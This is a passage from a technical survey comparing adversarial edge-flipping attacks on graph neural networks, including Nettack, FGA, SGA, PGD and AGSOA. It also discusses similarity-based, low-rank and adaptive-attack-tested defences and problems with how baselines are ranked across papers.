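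The paper also reports different results for the same settings. With the default μ = 0.6, AGSOA's result on Cora-ML is 83.6% in the main table but 81.3% in the separate test of μ. This 2.3-point difference is larger than AGSOA's lead over NAG-R on Citeseer against a GCN. As with MGA, the consistency of the ranking is more convincing than any single gap.

### The gradient rule or the structure module?

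Chen and Zhou tested the averaging module alone, under the name AGSOA-AT, against NAG without the rewiring. AGSOA-AT caused about 2% more targets to be misclassified on Cora, and it also did better on the other two graphs.

Neither attack had a budget limit in this test. The researchers note that both changed the number of edges in the graph by a similar net amount, but an attack that adds 50 edges and deletes 50 makes 100 flips with a net change of zero. The comparison therefore doesn't show that averaging finds better flips, since the attack that uses it may have made more of them.

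A second test gives a clearer answer. The researchers kept the averaging module and replaced AGSOA's structure module with either random changes or the rewiring method from NAG-R. On Cora, the full AGSOA did better than these versions by 4.6% and 3.2%. If those are percentage points, the results line up like this:

| Version | Gradient module | Structure module | Cora misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
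| NAG-R | Nesterov | NAG-R's rewiring | 76.5 |
| AGSOA-R | Average | Random changes | 76.7 |
| AGSOA-NAG | Average | NAG-R's rewiring | 78.1 |
| AGSOA | Average | Node similarity | 81.3 |

AGSOA leads NAG-R by 4.8 points on Cora. An estimated 1.6 points of that lead come from the gradient module, the only difference between NAG-R and AGSOA-NAG. An estimated 3.2 points, or two-thirds, come from the structure module, the only difference between AGSOA-NAG and AGSOA. The exact split is uncertain because the estimate combines separate experiments with no reported spread, but it doesn't support the idea that averaging gradients was the main improvement.

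The structure module does not seem to have helped on Cora-ML. AGSOA-AT reached 83.8% without it and 83.6% with it, and NAG alone also did better than NAG-R. Chen and Zhou point out that the unrestricted attacks reduced the number of edges in Cora-ML, and suggest that deletions do more damage than additions. The lack of a budget limit could explain the result equally well, because an attack that can delete any number of links becomes somewhat weaker when a second module has to restore the total degree.

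The researchers also ran AGSOA-AT as a global attack, with budgets of 1%, 3% and 5% of the edges. The fixed budgets make this a fairer test of the gradient rule. The table shows the percentage of all nodes misclassified at each budget.

| Graph | No attack | NAG-R | AGSOA-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 17.2 | 23.4 / 27.1 / 31.2 | 24.4 / 27.5 / 32.4 |
| Cora-ML | 16.5 | 27.2 / 29.6 / 31.1 | 28.1 / 29.1 / 31.5 |
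| Citeseer | 27.2 | 35.4 / 37.5 / 39.4 | 35.9 / 38.4 / 40.6 |

AGSOA-AT was ahead in eight of the nine comparisons, and its average lead across all nine was about 0.7 points. The exception was Cora-ML at 3%, where AGSOA-AT's figure was lower but the paper still marks it as the best. Averaging probably helps a little, at least in a global attack, where old gradients go out of date more slowly.

Chen and Zhou also count targets that the GCN misclassified before the attack, so the figures without an attack matter for the targeted results too. If they chose their targets at random, about 27 of AGSOA's 73.5 points on Citeseer could come from those targets.

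### After AGSOA

*VGFL-SA* (Chen and Zhou, 2025), a later structure attack by the same researchers, does not use the averaging rule. It targets a system in which several organisations hold different features and links for the same nodes and share only the vectors they compute from them. The attacker has no labels, so there is no classification loss to differentiate. Instead, the attack makes two altered copies of one organisation's graph by changing some edges and shuffling features between nodes, then computes a loss from how the model represents the two copies.

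The attacker adds the link gradients from both copies and flips the edge with the largest total. This sum also combines several gradients, but they all come from the current step, and adding them is meant to cancel the errors that the random alterations introduce. The attack then starts again for the next flip, with no momentum, look-ahead or average over past steps. Chen and Zhou did not compare it with NAG-R or AGSOA, even though both can also run as global attacks.

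*Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares its three targeted attack strategies with Nettack, FGA and SGA, but again not with NAG or NAG-R. It uses an ordinary GCN to choose which edges to flip, as FGA did in 2018.

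## Are the changed edges hard to notice, and can a defence remove them?

Günnemann notes that people can't practically check a graph for changes by eye, as they can a photograph, and that even defining how similar two graphs are is hard. Each attack therefore uses a numerical rule to keep its changes small or plausible. These rules mostly don't measure the clearest trace the attacks leave, the new edges between the target and nodes with unlike features. Early defences looked for that kind of trace and did well against Nettack, but did less well when researchers tested them against attackers who knew about the defence.

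### What the rules miss

| Rule | Attack | Changes it prevents | Changes it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on flips | FGA, MGA | Rewiring much of the graph | Replacing every neighbour of a node with few links |
| Similar degree distribution, plus a cap | Nettack | Giving one node many new links in a small graph | Swapping neighbours while keeping the overall mix of degrees |
| Constant total degree | NAG-R | Adding links without deleting as many | Any number of swaps, anywhere in the graph |
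| Nearly constant total degree, with some flips chosen by similarity | AGSOA | A large net gain or loss of links | Swaps, including links to dissimilar nodes chosen by gradient |

Suppose a paper has four links and an attacker replaces all four neighbours with papers on another subject. The total degree stays the same. If each old neighbour starts with one more link than the paper that replaces it, the two exchange degrees, so the degree distribution doesn't change and Nettack's test statistic stays at zero. The four replacements take eight flips, which FGA's cap of 20 would allow. Nettack's budget of six would allow only three replacements.

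Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) give a more extreme example in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. Someone could rewire the whole graph by repeatedly swapping endpoints between two random edges, without changing the degree distribution. Only a cap on edge flips would prevent this.

A cap on edge flips that looks strict for the whole graph can be loose for one node. Five flips equal about 0.1% of Cora's edges, but a typical paper has fewer than five links. The degree rules have a different gap, because they don't depend on what the linked papers are about.

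### The pattern the attacks leave

The 2020 follow-up to the Nettack paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, presents its findings on which edges Nettack tends to choose as a first step towards detecting attacks. Wu and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in several attacks, including Nettack and FGSM. These attacks added edges more often than they deleted them, and tended to link the target to nodes with different features and labels.

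To measure this, Wu and colleagues used the Jaccard similarity of two papers' word lists:

J = M₁₁ / (M₁₁ + M₁₀ + M₀₁)

M₁₁ is the number of words that appear in both papers, and M₁₀ and M₀₁ are the numbers of words that appear in only one of them. Two papers with 20 words each, four of them shared, have a similarity of 4/36, or 0.11. In one attack on a paper with three links, Nettack deleted a link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 to the target and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

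*Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* turns the pattern into a score for each possible new link. The noise of a link between target u and another node v is

LN(u, v) = DIS(u, v) / √( (d̃_u + 1)(d̃_v + 1) )

The denominator reflects the weight that a GCN would give the new neighbour. Since d̃_u is the same for every candidate, the attacker can ignore it when ranking them. DIS(u, v) is −Σ_c p_u(c) ln p_v(c), where p_u and p_v are the class probabilities that a surrogate GCN assigns to the two nodes. It is large when the surrogate confidently puts the nodes in different classes.

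For example, suppose the surrogate gives the target a 90% chance of belonging to class A and a 10% chance of belonging to class B. A candidate with the opposite probabilities has a DIS of 2.08, and one with the same probabilities as the target has 0.33. If each candidate has one link, their scores without the d̃_u term are 1.20 and 0.19. If the first candidate had ten links instead, its score would be 0.60.

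The researchers built three attacks on this score. NGA adds the highest-scoring links. NMA uses the score to make a shortlist five times as long as the budget, then repeatedly adds the link that most lowers the surrogate's probability for the true class. NMAB works like NMA but keeps several promising combinations at each step rather than one. The tests were evasion attacks on 1,000 random nodes per graph, with a budget equal to the target's number of links. The table shows success rates in per cent for Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, in that order. GAT is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

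| Attack | Against a GCN | Against a GAT | Seconds per target on Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 90.4 / 83.4 / 96.8 | 73.9 / 65.0 / 91.1 | 30.9 |
| FGA | 90.3 / 88.4 / 97.7 | 54.7 / 51.6 / 90.1 | 18.0 |
| NGA | 74.7 / 62.2 / 90.7 | 46.3 / 60.2 / 74.3 | 0.01 |
| NMA | 93.6 / 93.4 / 98.0 | 60.8 / 63.7 / 88.7 | 1.4 |
| NMAB | 96.8 / 95.3 / 98.4 | 65.8 / 67.0 / 89.5 | 7.3 |

NGA never tests how a link changes the prediction, yet it succeeds on most targets against a GCN, so class and degree alone explain much of what makes a link harmful. NMA's lead over Nettack is less informative than this result because NMA chose its links using a GCN, while Nettack used a linear model. Against a GAT, which matched neither surrogate, Nettack did better than NMA on all three graphs.

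The nodes that NMA and NMAB chose almost never shared the target's class. On Cora, the nodes NMA chose had 1.7 links on average, compared with 4.1 for the whole graph. This is weak evidence about attacks in general, though, because the shortlist already favours such nodes.

SGA picks nodes from the target's second most likely class. On Cora, only 31% of NMA's choices came from that class, compared with 89% on Pubmed, which has only three classes. The study covers only added links on homophilic graphs, and the researchers did not test their attacks against defences.

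### Filtering edges by similarity

If false edges join papers with nothing in common, a defender can delete such edges before training. Wu and colleagues proposed removing every edge between papers with a Jaccard similarity of zero, which takes a single pass over the edges. This hardly affected accuracy on clean graphs, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer, although these averages leave out runs with unusually low accuracy.

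The idea of deleting edges between dissimilar nodes came from letting a GCN learn a weight for each edge. After Nettack attacked one paper in the graph, an ordinary GCN gave it the wrong class with 99.8% confidence. With learned weights, the network gave the right class with 91.2% confidence, and most of the edges between dissimilar nodes had received low weights. Deleting those edges beforehand was a simpler way to get a similar effect.

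In a test on 40 targets per graph, the filter raised the share of targets classified correctly after Nettack from 2.5% to 60% on Cora and from 2.5% to 77.5% on Citeseer. In *DefenseVGAE*, Zhang and Ma (2020) tested the filter on 500 targets per graph that the surrogate had classified correctly, and let Nettack change only edges. The table shows the percentage of targets that the retrained model still classified correctly.

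| Graph | Defence | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | None | 54.8 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Cora | Jaccard filter | 68.6 | 46.8 | 32.8 | 21.6 | 15.4 |
| Citeseer | None | 28.6 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Citeseer | Jaccard filter | 79.8 | 67.0 | 54.8 | 46.6 | 39.4 |

The filter helped at every budget, but much less on Cora than Wu and colleagues' figures suggest. Zhang and Ma were promoting a rival defence, which did better than the filter on Cora and worse on Citeseer. The filter also can't work on Pol.Blogs, which has no features to compare.

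GNNGuard filters edges each time the network mixes information between neighbours, using the cosine similarity of the neighbours' current vectors, h_u · h_v / (‖h_u‖ ‖h_v‖). It also smooths the results from one layer to the next. Unlike the Jaccard filter, which makes one decision from the original words, GNNGuard can treat the same edge differently in different layers.

Both defences can remove a false edge, but neither can restore a real edge that the attacker has deleted.

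### Keeping a low-rank version of the graph

Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, published in 2020, proposed a defence that doesn't depend on similarity. It uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered from largest to smallest. The defence keeps only the first r:

A_r = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

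The singular values σ give the size of each pattern, and the vectors u and v show which nodes take part in it. The largest patterns tend to capture broad structure, such as large groups of connected papers. Nettack's flips mostly changed the small patterns, so dropping them should remove most of the attack.

The value of r is chosen so that the attack should fall among the patterns that the defence discards. This should happen if the r-th singular value of the graph is larger than the largest singular value of the matrix of changes. If an attacker makes n flips, all at the target, the latter is √n. Nettack's budget for a target with d links is d + 2 flips, which gives √(d + 2), or about 2.4 for a paper with four links. Entezari and colleagues estimated that, with r = 10, fewer than 0.4% of nodes in each graph had enough links for √(d + 2) to reach the graph's tenth singular value.

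This comparison covers the sizes of the patterns but ignores their directions, so a small change that lines up with one of the ten largest patterns can survive.

Entezari and colleagues applied the approximation to both edges and features, and allowed Nettack to change both. These are the percentages of targets classified correctly:

| Graph | Clean, no defence | Clean, rank 10 | Nettack, no defence | Nettack, rank 10 |
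|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 83 | 80 | 2 | 64 |
| Cora-ML | 82 | 76 | 1 | 59 |
| Pol.Blogs | 90 | 84 | 9 | 62 |

Ten patterns are too few to represent the individual neighbours of thousands of papers, so the defence also loses genuine edges. Zhang and Ma found that it does much more damage than this table shows. With the defence, test accuracy on clean graphs fell from 80.4% to 64.2% for Cora and from 68.1% to 59.4% for Citeseer, and they left it out of their Nettack tests on those graphs. It worked better on the denser Pol.Blogs, where clean accuracy fell by less than two points. After five flips, the defended model classified 79.6% of targets correctly, compared with 59.4% without a defence.

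Entezari and colleagues also attacked their own defence with LowBlow, which replaces the largest patterns in Nettack's changes with patterns from the original graph. The defended GCN then classified only 31% to 38% of targets correctly. But LowBlow failed the degree test, and when they restricted it to edges that preserved the degree distribution, its changes looked like Nettack's again. They concluded that unnoticeable attacks affect the small patterns, so a low-rank defence can largely remove these attacks.

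### Attackers who know about the defence

That conclusion did not hold up well. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) tested defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. They surveyed 49 published defences and chose seven of different kinds before running any experiments. These included the Jaccard filter, the low-rank defence and GNNGuard.

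The Jaccard filter took about half an hour to break. An attacker can avoid edges the filter would delete, for instance by linking the target only to papers that share at least one word with it.

The low-rank defence took about three days. Nettack wastes flips on edges that the approximation removes, and gradients through the SVD are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the defence with an easier calculation while choosing flips:

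LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ W

LRA is the low-rank approximation, δA is the matrix of changes and ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. W gives more weight to edges that line up with the graph's largest patterns, so the attacker can pick edges that the defence will keep. These edges often led to nodes that already had many links, whereas Nettack usually picks nodes with few. The researchers then tested the chosen flips against the full defence. They note that Nettack could use the same weights in its own scores.

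LowBlow produced a matrix full of fractional entries, which isn't a set of edge flips. The adaptive attacks used real flips and still did more damage. They didn't have to pass a test of the degree distribution, so they don't directly disprove the claim about attacks that preserve it. But that test barely restricts a few flips in a large graph, so it probably wouldn't have stopped a targeted attack from defeating the defence.

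For the targeted tests, Mujkanovic and colleagues used 120 nodes from each of five data splits of Cora-ML and Citeseer. Each node had between 1 and 25 links. They allowed budgets of up to twice the target's number of links and recorded the strongest attack at each budget. They also tuned the defences for robustness, so poor default settings don't explain the results.

Across targeted and global attacks, the adaptive versions lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN under global attack, and most gave little or no benefit against targeted attacks. The non-adaptive attack in the targeted comparison was always Nettack run against a GCN, so good results against Nettack had been weak evidence that these defences were robust.

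The best attack depended on the defence. Deleting edges was especially useful against GNNGuard, for example, which is consistent with its filter being unable to restore them. The most effective targeted method overall was a greedy brute-force search that tried each possible edge flip on the defended model. Nettack works similarly but scores flips on a simplified surrogate, so its basic approach still worked once the attacker used the defended model instead.

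The adaptive attacker knew everything about the model and its data, which a real attacker probably would not. A defence that stops only Nettack may therefore still have some practical value. But an attacker who knows only that the defender removes links between papers with no words in common can get around that filter.

*GPromptShield* (2026) makes the same criticism of defences that use one property to separate false edges from real ones. It describes an alternative that trains a detector on edges generated by attacks and treats false edges as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model normally receives. This avoids a hand-written rule, but the detector could still miss edges unlike those it was trained on.

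### When the correct class may change

Gosch and colleagues question an assumption behind all the defences, that the original prediction is still the right one after the attack. If most of a paper's neighbours are on one subject and an attacker replaces them with papers on another, the classifier may be right to change its prediction. Dai and colleagues had given a similar reason for allowing only one deletion in their tests of GradArgmax.

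On a real graph, nobody can say exactly when changed edges make a different class more likely for a node. Gosch and colleagues therefore generated graphs from a known formula, the contextual stochastic block model. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. The chance of a link was 0.63% between two nodes in the same class and 0.15% between nodes in different classes, which gives about as many links per node as in Cora. Each node also had 21 numerical features drawn from its class's bell curve. A parameter K set the distance between the two classes' averages, so the features gave little information about a node's class when K was small and almost determined it when K was 5.

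Because they knew the formula, they could calculate the most likely class of a new node before and after an attack. Each link to a node of some class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by about 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. If a node from class A has three neighbours in A and one in class B, its links alone favour A by about 18 to 1. After an attacker adds three links to class B, they favour B by about 4 to 1. At K = 1, a typical node's features multiply the odds for its own class by only 1.65, so B is still more likely. At K = 3, the features multiply those odds by about 90, so A remains the more likely class.

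The researchers linked each test node to nodes of the other class and recorded the percentage of cases in which its most likely class changed.

| Budget | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 links | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 links | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 links | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| The node's own number of links | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
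| That number plus two | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The last row uses Nettack's original budget. At K = 1, spending all of it this way changed the correct answer for almost every node. Cora may be fairly close to K = 1, since edges raised accuracy by 26 percentage points on Cora in Kipf and Welling's tests and by 23 points for the best possible classifier at K = 1. The comparison is rough because Cora has seven classes and real papers don't follow the formula.

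The same tests revealed the opposite problem, which Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness. A model is over-robust if it keeps its old prediction after the most likely class has changed. At K = 0.5, they used a deliberately weak attack that linked the target to the nodes of the other class whose features were most similar to its own. About 30% of the GCN's measured robustness under this attack was over-robustness, compared with 11% under Nettack. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known classes along the edges, reduced the figure for the weak attack to 21% without lowering accuracy.

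A similar effect may occur on real graphs. On Cora-ML, half of the papers with a single link kept their predicted class through more than ten changes under a version of the weak attack. Some of this may be over-robustness, but Gosch and colleagues could not measure it because nobody knows the correct class after each change. A defence can make over-robustness worse if it preserves the old prediction when the changed links support a different class.

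The seriousness of the objection depends on what the class means. A paper on neural networks is still about neural networks after someone adds false citations, and a fraudster who fakes links to honest customers is still a fraudster. The changed prediction is then wrong, and the attack is a real security problem. But even the best possible classifier would make the same mistake if it treated the links as genuine, so the attack doesn't reveal a flaw particular to GNNs. An attack's success rate includes both these cases and ones where a better model would have predicted correctly.

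Comparisons between models are less affected. When Gosch and colleagues used strong attacks, models ranked in the same order by ordinary robustness as by a measure that accounts for changes in the correct class. With weak attacks, the two orders could differ substantially.

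## Which attacks became the standard baselines?

Researchers usually compare a new attack with older ones, called baselines. For targeted structure attacks, the usual baselines became Nettack and FGA, often along with an attack that picks edges partly at random. MGA, NAG-R and AGSOA have not been adopted as widely. The choice of baselines matters because many rankings are inferred. If FGA beat Nettack in one paper and MGA beat FGA in the next, researchers may assume that MGA would beat Nettack without testing it.

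### How the usual set formed

Zügner and colleagues had no earlier attack on GNNs to compare Nettack with, so they used a random attack and a version of FGSM adapted from image classification. Chen and colleagues then compared FGA with Nettack, a random attack and DICE ("Disconnect Internally, Connect Externally"). Waniek and colleagues had designed DICE to hide a community from detection algorithms by deleting links inside it and adding links to nodes outside. When DICE is used against node classification, classes take the place of communities.

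The table shows which attacks each later paper used for comparison. RL-S2V is the reinforcement-learning attack that Dai and colleagues published alongside GradArgmax.

| New attack or study | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Nettack (2018) | Random edges, FGSM |
| FGA (2018) | Random edges, DICE, Nettack |
| MGA (2020) | FGA |
| SGA (2020) | Random edges, DICE, GradArgmax, Nettack |
| AGSOA (2024) | Random edges, GradArgmax, FGA, MGA, TUA, NAG-R |
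| *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) | Nettack, FGA, SGA |
| Benchmark by Ngo and colleagues (2026) | Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD and GOttack, among others |

AGSOA is the exception because Chen and Zhou did not test Nettack. They describe it as an attack that uses gradients to change edges, but Nettack computes the exact surrogate loss after each flip.

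Two attacks with the same name in this table may work differently. For example, the random attack in the Nettack paper links the target only to nodes of other classes, while the one in the FGA paper flips edges anywhere in the graph. Li and colleagues, who developed SGA, add or delete random edges at the target with equal probability, regardless of class.

The DICE baseline also differs between studies. For a target paper with four links and a budget of 20 flips, Chen and colleagues delete two links at random and add 18 links to papers of other classes. Li and colleagues allow only four flips for the same paper, choose at random each time whether to add or delete a link, and delete only links within the target's class.

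On Cora, DICE fooled a GCN on only 55% of targets, even with eighteen bad links per target. This is probably because the new neighbours come from six different classes, about three from each, while the target keeps two original neighbours and its own word features. Nettack does more damage with fewer links because it looks for changes that favour the most likely wrong class.

DICE did much better against methods that ignore node features. Against DeepWalk on Cora, it succeeded on 93.5% of targets and Nettack on 94.1%, both averaging 7.2 flips. Against LINE on Citeseer, DICE had the higher success rate, 96.7% to 95.8%, but needed about one more flip on average. Leaving out DICE therefore removes a useful check when the victim is not a GCN, because a sophisticated attack that barely beats it has gained little from its calculations.

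GradArgmax also changed as it became a baseline. In its original node-classification tests, it could only delete one edge. Li and colleagues allowed as many edge flips as the target had links, so a deletion-only attack could have removed every link. They considered that comparison unfair and used a version that can also add edges.

### The trouble with ranking by inference

The tables of success rates for MGA compare it only with FGA. Chen and colleagues explain that FGA had already outperformed Nettack, GradArgmax and RL-S2V, but the FGA paper had tested only Nettack of those three. While studying MGA, the group also ran the others and analysed which links each attack chose, but it left their success rates out of the tables.

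Chen and Zhou later compared GradArgmax with FGA and found that FGA was not always the stronger attack, contrary to the assumed order. On Cora, GradArgmax had the higher misclassification rate against a GCN (59.6% to 58.1%) and against ChebNet (58.5% to 57.2%). FGA was ahead against SGC on Cora and in all six comparisons on the other two graphs. GradArgmax's two leads were small, but they show that it was not so clearly weaker that it could safely be ignored.

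*Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* left out GradArgmax and DICE because FGA and SGA had outperformed them. That is a reasonable way to save computing time when the gap is very large. In the SGA tests, for example, a GCN still classified 60.2% of Cora targets correctly after DICE and only 2.4% after Nettack. A different GNN or a slightly different budget is unlikely to reverse that ranking.

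Smaller gaps are another matter. Inferring a ranking from separate papers is safe only if the data, budget, targets and victim stay the same, and all four changed:

| Attack or study | Graphs | Budget per target | Targets | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Cora-ML, Citeseer, Pol.Blogs | Number of links plus two | 40 per split, half chosen by margin | GCN, CLN, DeepWalk; retrained |
| FGA | Cora, Citeseer, Pol.Blogs | Up to 20 flips | 20 per class, plus hubs and bridges | GCN and five embedding methods; retrained |
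| MGA | Same as FGA | Up to 20 flips | Same design as FGA | GCN and three embedding methods; retrained |
| SGA | Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, Reddit | Number of links | 1,000 random test nodes | Five GNNs; retrained |
| AGSOA | Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer | Limit on change in total degree | Varies | GCN, SGC, ChebNet; retraining not stated |
| *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* | Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed | Number of links | 1,000 random test nodes | GCN, SGC, GAT; fixed weights |

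The experiments also differ in less visible ways. Li and colleagues attack each target separately, so the changes made for one target cannot affect another. Chen and Zhou found that AGSOA's misclassification rate on Cora-ML fell from 84.8% with 200 targets to 83.2% with 250, and suggest that the attacked nodes influenced each other. That could happen only if several targets shared one altered graph.

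Ranking attacks by combining results from separate papers can give the wrong order. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* compared Nettack, FGA and SGA directly, and Nettack ranked highest of the three. Its average rank among six attacks was 2.22, compared with 3.56 for FGA and 4.89 for SGA. Combining the FGA and SGA papers would put Nettack last, because FGA beat it in the first and SGA was slightly ahead of it in most of the tests in the second.

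This comparison is also flawed, because FGA used a GCN with a ReLU as its surrogate while Nettack and SGA used a linear one. It shows that results from separate papers can't settle which attack is best, but it doesn't settle the question either.

### SGA

SGA, the Simplified Gradient-based Attack, became a comparator mainly because it is fast. Li and colleagues compute gradients only on the target's two-hop neighbourhood, plus a few nodes that the attacker might want to link to the target. The attack works as follows:

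1. Train a linear GCN on the clean graph and find the target's second most likely class.
2. Extract all nodes within two links of the target and the edges between them.
3. Compute the link gradient between the target and every node in the second most likely class. Keep the Δ nodes with the largest gradients, where Δ is the budget.
4. Compute the gradient of ln Z(t, c′) − ln Z(t, c) for each candidate edge, where c is the target's true class and c′ is the second most likely one.
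5. Multiply each gradient by 1 − 2A_ij, which is +1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one. Flip the edge with the highest result.
6. If the flip added a link, bring in the new neighbour's own neighbours, since they are now within two links of the target.
7. Repeat from step 4 until the budget runs out.

The small graph gives the same class scores for the target as the full graph if the weights in Â use each node's link count in the full graph. Otherwise, nodes at the boundary of the small graph would have too few links counted and get too much weight.

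On Cora, a class contains about 355 papers on average. For a target with four links, SGA shortlists only four of them as possible new neighbours. If every flip adds a link, the attack links the target to all four, in some order. Recomputing the gradient can therefore change which links SGA deletes and how many it adds, but it cannot add a better neighbour from outside the shortlist.

Li and colleagues estimate that SGA should be faster than Nettack by a factor of roughly

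|𝒜|N / (d² + d|𝒜|)

where N is the number of nodes, d is the average number of links per node and |𝒜| is the number of attacker nodes. For a direct attack on Citeseer, this gives 134. In the experiment, SGA took 0.006 seconds per target and Nettack took 0.722, a factor of 120. On Pubmed, the times were 0.02 and 39.5 seconds, nearly 2,000 times faster. These figures leave out the time needed to train the surrogate.

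SGA's speed came with little loss of attack strength. On Pubmed, a retrained GCN classified 2.0% of targets correctly after SGA and 3.4% after Nettack. In influencer attacks on Cora, the figures were 56.2% and 56.4%. Nettack was stronger in some other cases. One was on Citeseer against GraphSAGE, a GNN that samples a fixed number of neighbours and keeps each node's own features separate from theirs. There, SGA left 30.2% of targets correctly classified and Nettack left 27.9%.

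On Reddit, neither Nettack nor GradArgmax could complete the attack. SGA took 12.2 seconds per target and lowered the GCN's accuracy on the targets from 93.6% to 5.4%. The average Reddit post has about 100 links, so the budget was also about 100 flips. The result shows that SGA can handle a large graph, but not that changing a few edges is enough on a graph like this.

SGA has no degree test. To see how much this mattered, Li and colleagues measured changes in degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others with a similar number of links. For direct attacks on Cora, the average relative change was 0.14% for Nettack, 0.17% for SGA and 0.29% for GradArgmax. By this measure SGA was almost as inconspicuous as Nettack, although a change to one node barely affects any average over a whole graph.

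It is unclear why SGA did so much worse in the 2025 comparison. Against a GCN on Citeseer, its success rate was 66.9%, compared with 83.4% for Nettack. On Pubmed, the rates were almost equal, at 96.0% and 96.8%. SGA's focus on a single rival class could explain this pattern, since Pubmed has only three classes, but SGA had the same focus in the original tests and did slightly better than Nettack on Citeseer. The victim's weights were fixed in 2025, which should make an attack easier. A difference in the code is therefore a possible cause.

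### PGD and PR-BCD

FGA, Nettack and SGA commit to one flip at a time. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Xu and colleagues applied to graphs in 2019, delays that decision. It gives every possible flip a value s between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the values together. The altered adjacency matrix has entries

A′_ij = A_ij + (1 − 2A_ij) s_ij

so s = 0 leaves an edge as it is, s = 1 flips it, and values in between create a partial link. The attack then repeats two steps:

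1. Move each s a little in the direction that raises the victim's loss.
2. Adjust the values so that they all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to no more than the budget.

The second step is the projection. If the values exceed the budget, it subtracts the same number from all of them and then cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. For example, suppose that the budget is two flips and a gradient step produces these values for four possible edges:

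| Possible flip | After gradient step | After subtracting 0.25 | After cutting off |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.30 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| b | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| c | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| d | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Total | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At the end, PGD treats the values as probabilities and draws several random graphs. In this example, every graph includes flip a, 65% include b and 35% include c. About 23% include all three flips, which exceeds the budget, so the attacker discards those graphs and keeps the most damaging of the rest.

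PGD can correct an early mistake by lowering a flip's value again if the flip stops looking useful. It can also account for interactions between flips, which FGA does only after committing to one of them. The disadvantage is that PGD's values represent partial links, so a set of values that does a lot of damage may not produce an equally damaging graph once each edge has to be present or absent.

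Xu and colleagues designed PGD as a global attack and found that changing a small share of a graph's edges noticeably lowered a GCN's accuracy. The DeepRobust library also lists PGD as a global attack. To attack one node, a researcher can replace the loss over many nodes with the target's own loss. For a direct attack, the researcher can also allow only edge flips that involve the target.

A global attack has to store a value for every pair of nodes. That is 3.7 million values on Cora, but about 27 billion on Reddit. At four bytes each, the values for Reddit would take over 100 gigabytes, not counting gradients.

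PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent) avoids this by working with a random sample of possible edges, called a block, at any one time. Geisler and colleagues introduced it in 2021. It runs PGD's gradient and projection steps on the block, keeps the edges whose values have grown, replaces those near zero with new random ones, and repeats. Memory use depends on the size of the block, so a block of a million edges needs about four megabytes for its values, however large the graph is.

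PR-BCD can't choose an edge it never samples, and on a very large graph it samples only a small fraction of the possible edges. This may not matter much, because many edges are probably almost as harmful as the best ones. Geisler and colleagues used the method to attack graphs with millions of nodes, which are far too large for attacks that store every pair of nodes.

Sampling helps much less in a direct attack on one node. Even on Reddit, a target has only about 233,000 possible flips, and storing one value for each takes less than a megabyte. PR-BCD's memory savings matter mostly for global and unlimited attacks.

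### GOttack

Alom and colleagues' GOttack (2025) chooses nodes by their position in the graph's local structure. It starts from small patterns of connected nodes, such as a chain or a triangle. In a chain of three nodes, the two ends play the same role and the middle node plays another. Each distinct role is called an orbit. Counting how often a node appears in each orbit describes its surroundings without using its features or class.

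The attack uses these counts to find nodes whose positions make them especially harmful as new neighbours, then uses a surrogate model to choose among them. SGA and NMA also shortlist nodes, but their shortlists depend on the nodes' classes.

In their own tests, Alom and colleagues found that GOttack had the highest average misclassification rate and ran faster than the other attacks. Alom also worked on the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, in which GOttack did not always perform best.

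### The role of shared code

An attack is much easier to use as a baseline if someone has already put it in a library. The introduction to DeepRobust lists five targeted attacks: Nettack, FGA, RL-S2V, a random attack and the integrated-gradients attack of Wu and colleagues. It includes DICE and PGD among the global attacks. MGA, NAG-R and AGSOA are in neither list. This may be one reason later researchers kept using FGA as the standard gradient attack even though MGA had outperformed it in two papers.

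A library also makes comparisons more consistent, since everyone can run the same code, but researchers still have to choose the surrogate model. DeepRobust's examples use a GCN with 16 hidden units and no ReLU. This suits Nettack, but the published FGA uses a GCN with a ReLU, so a researcher who reuses the example surrogate for FGA is testing a linear version of the attack.

With a linear surrogate, FGA can be compared fairly with Nettack, but its surrogate no longer matches a GCN victim. The published attack also has unlimited and indirect versions, so a paper that reports a result for "FGA" needs to state which surrogate it used and which edges the attacker could flip.

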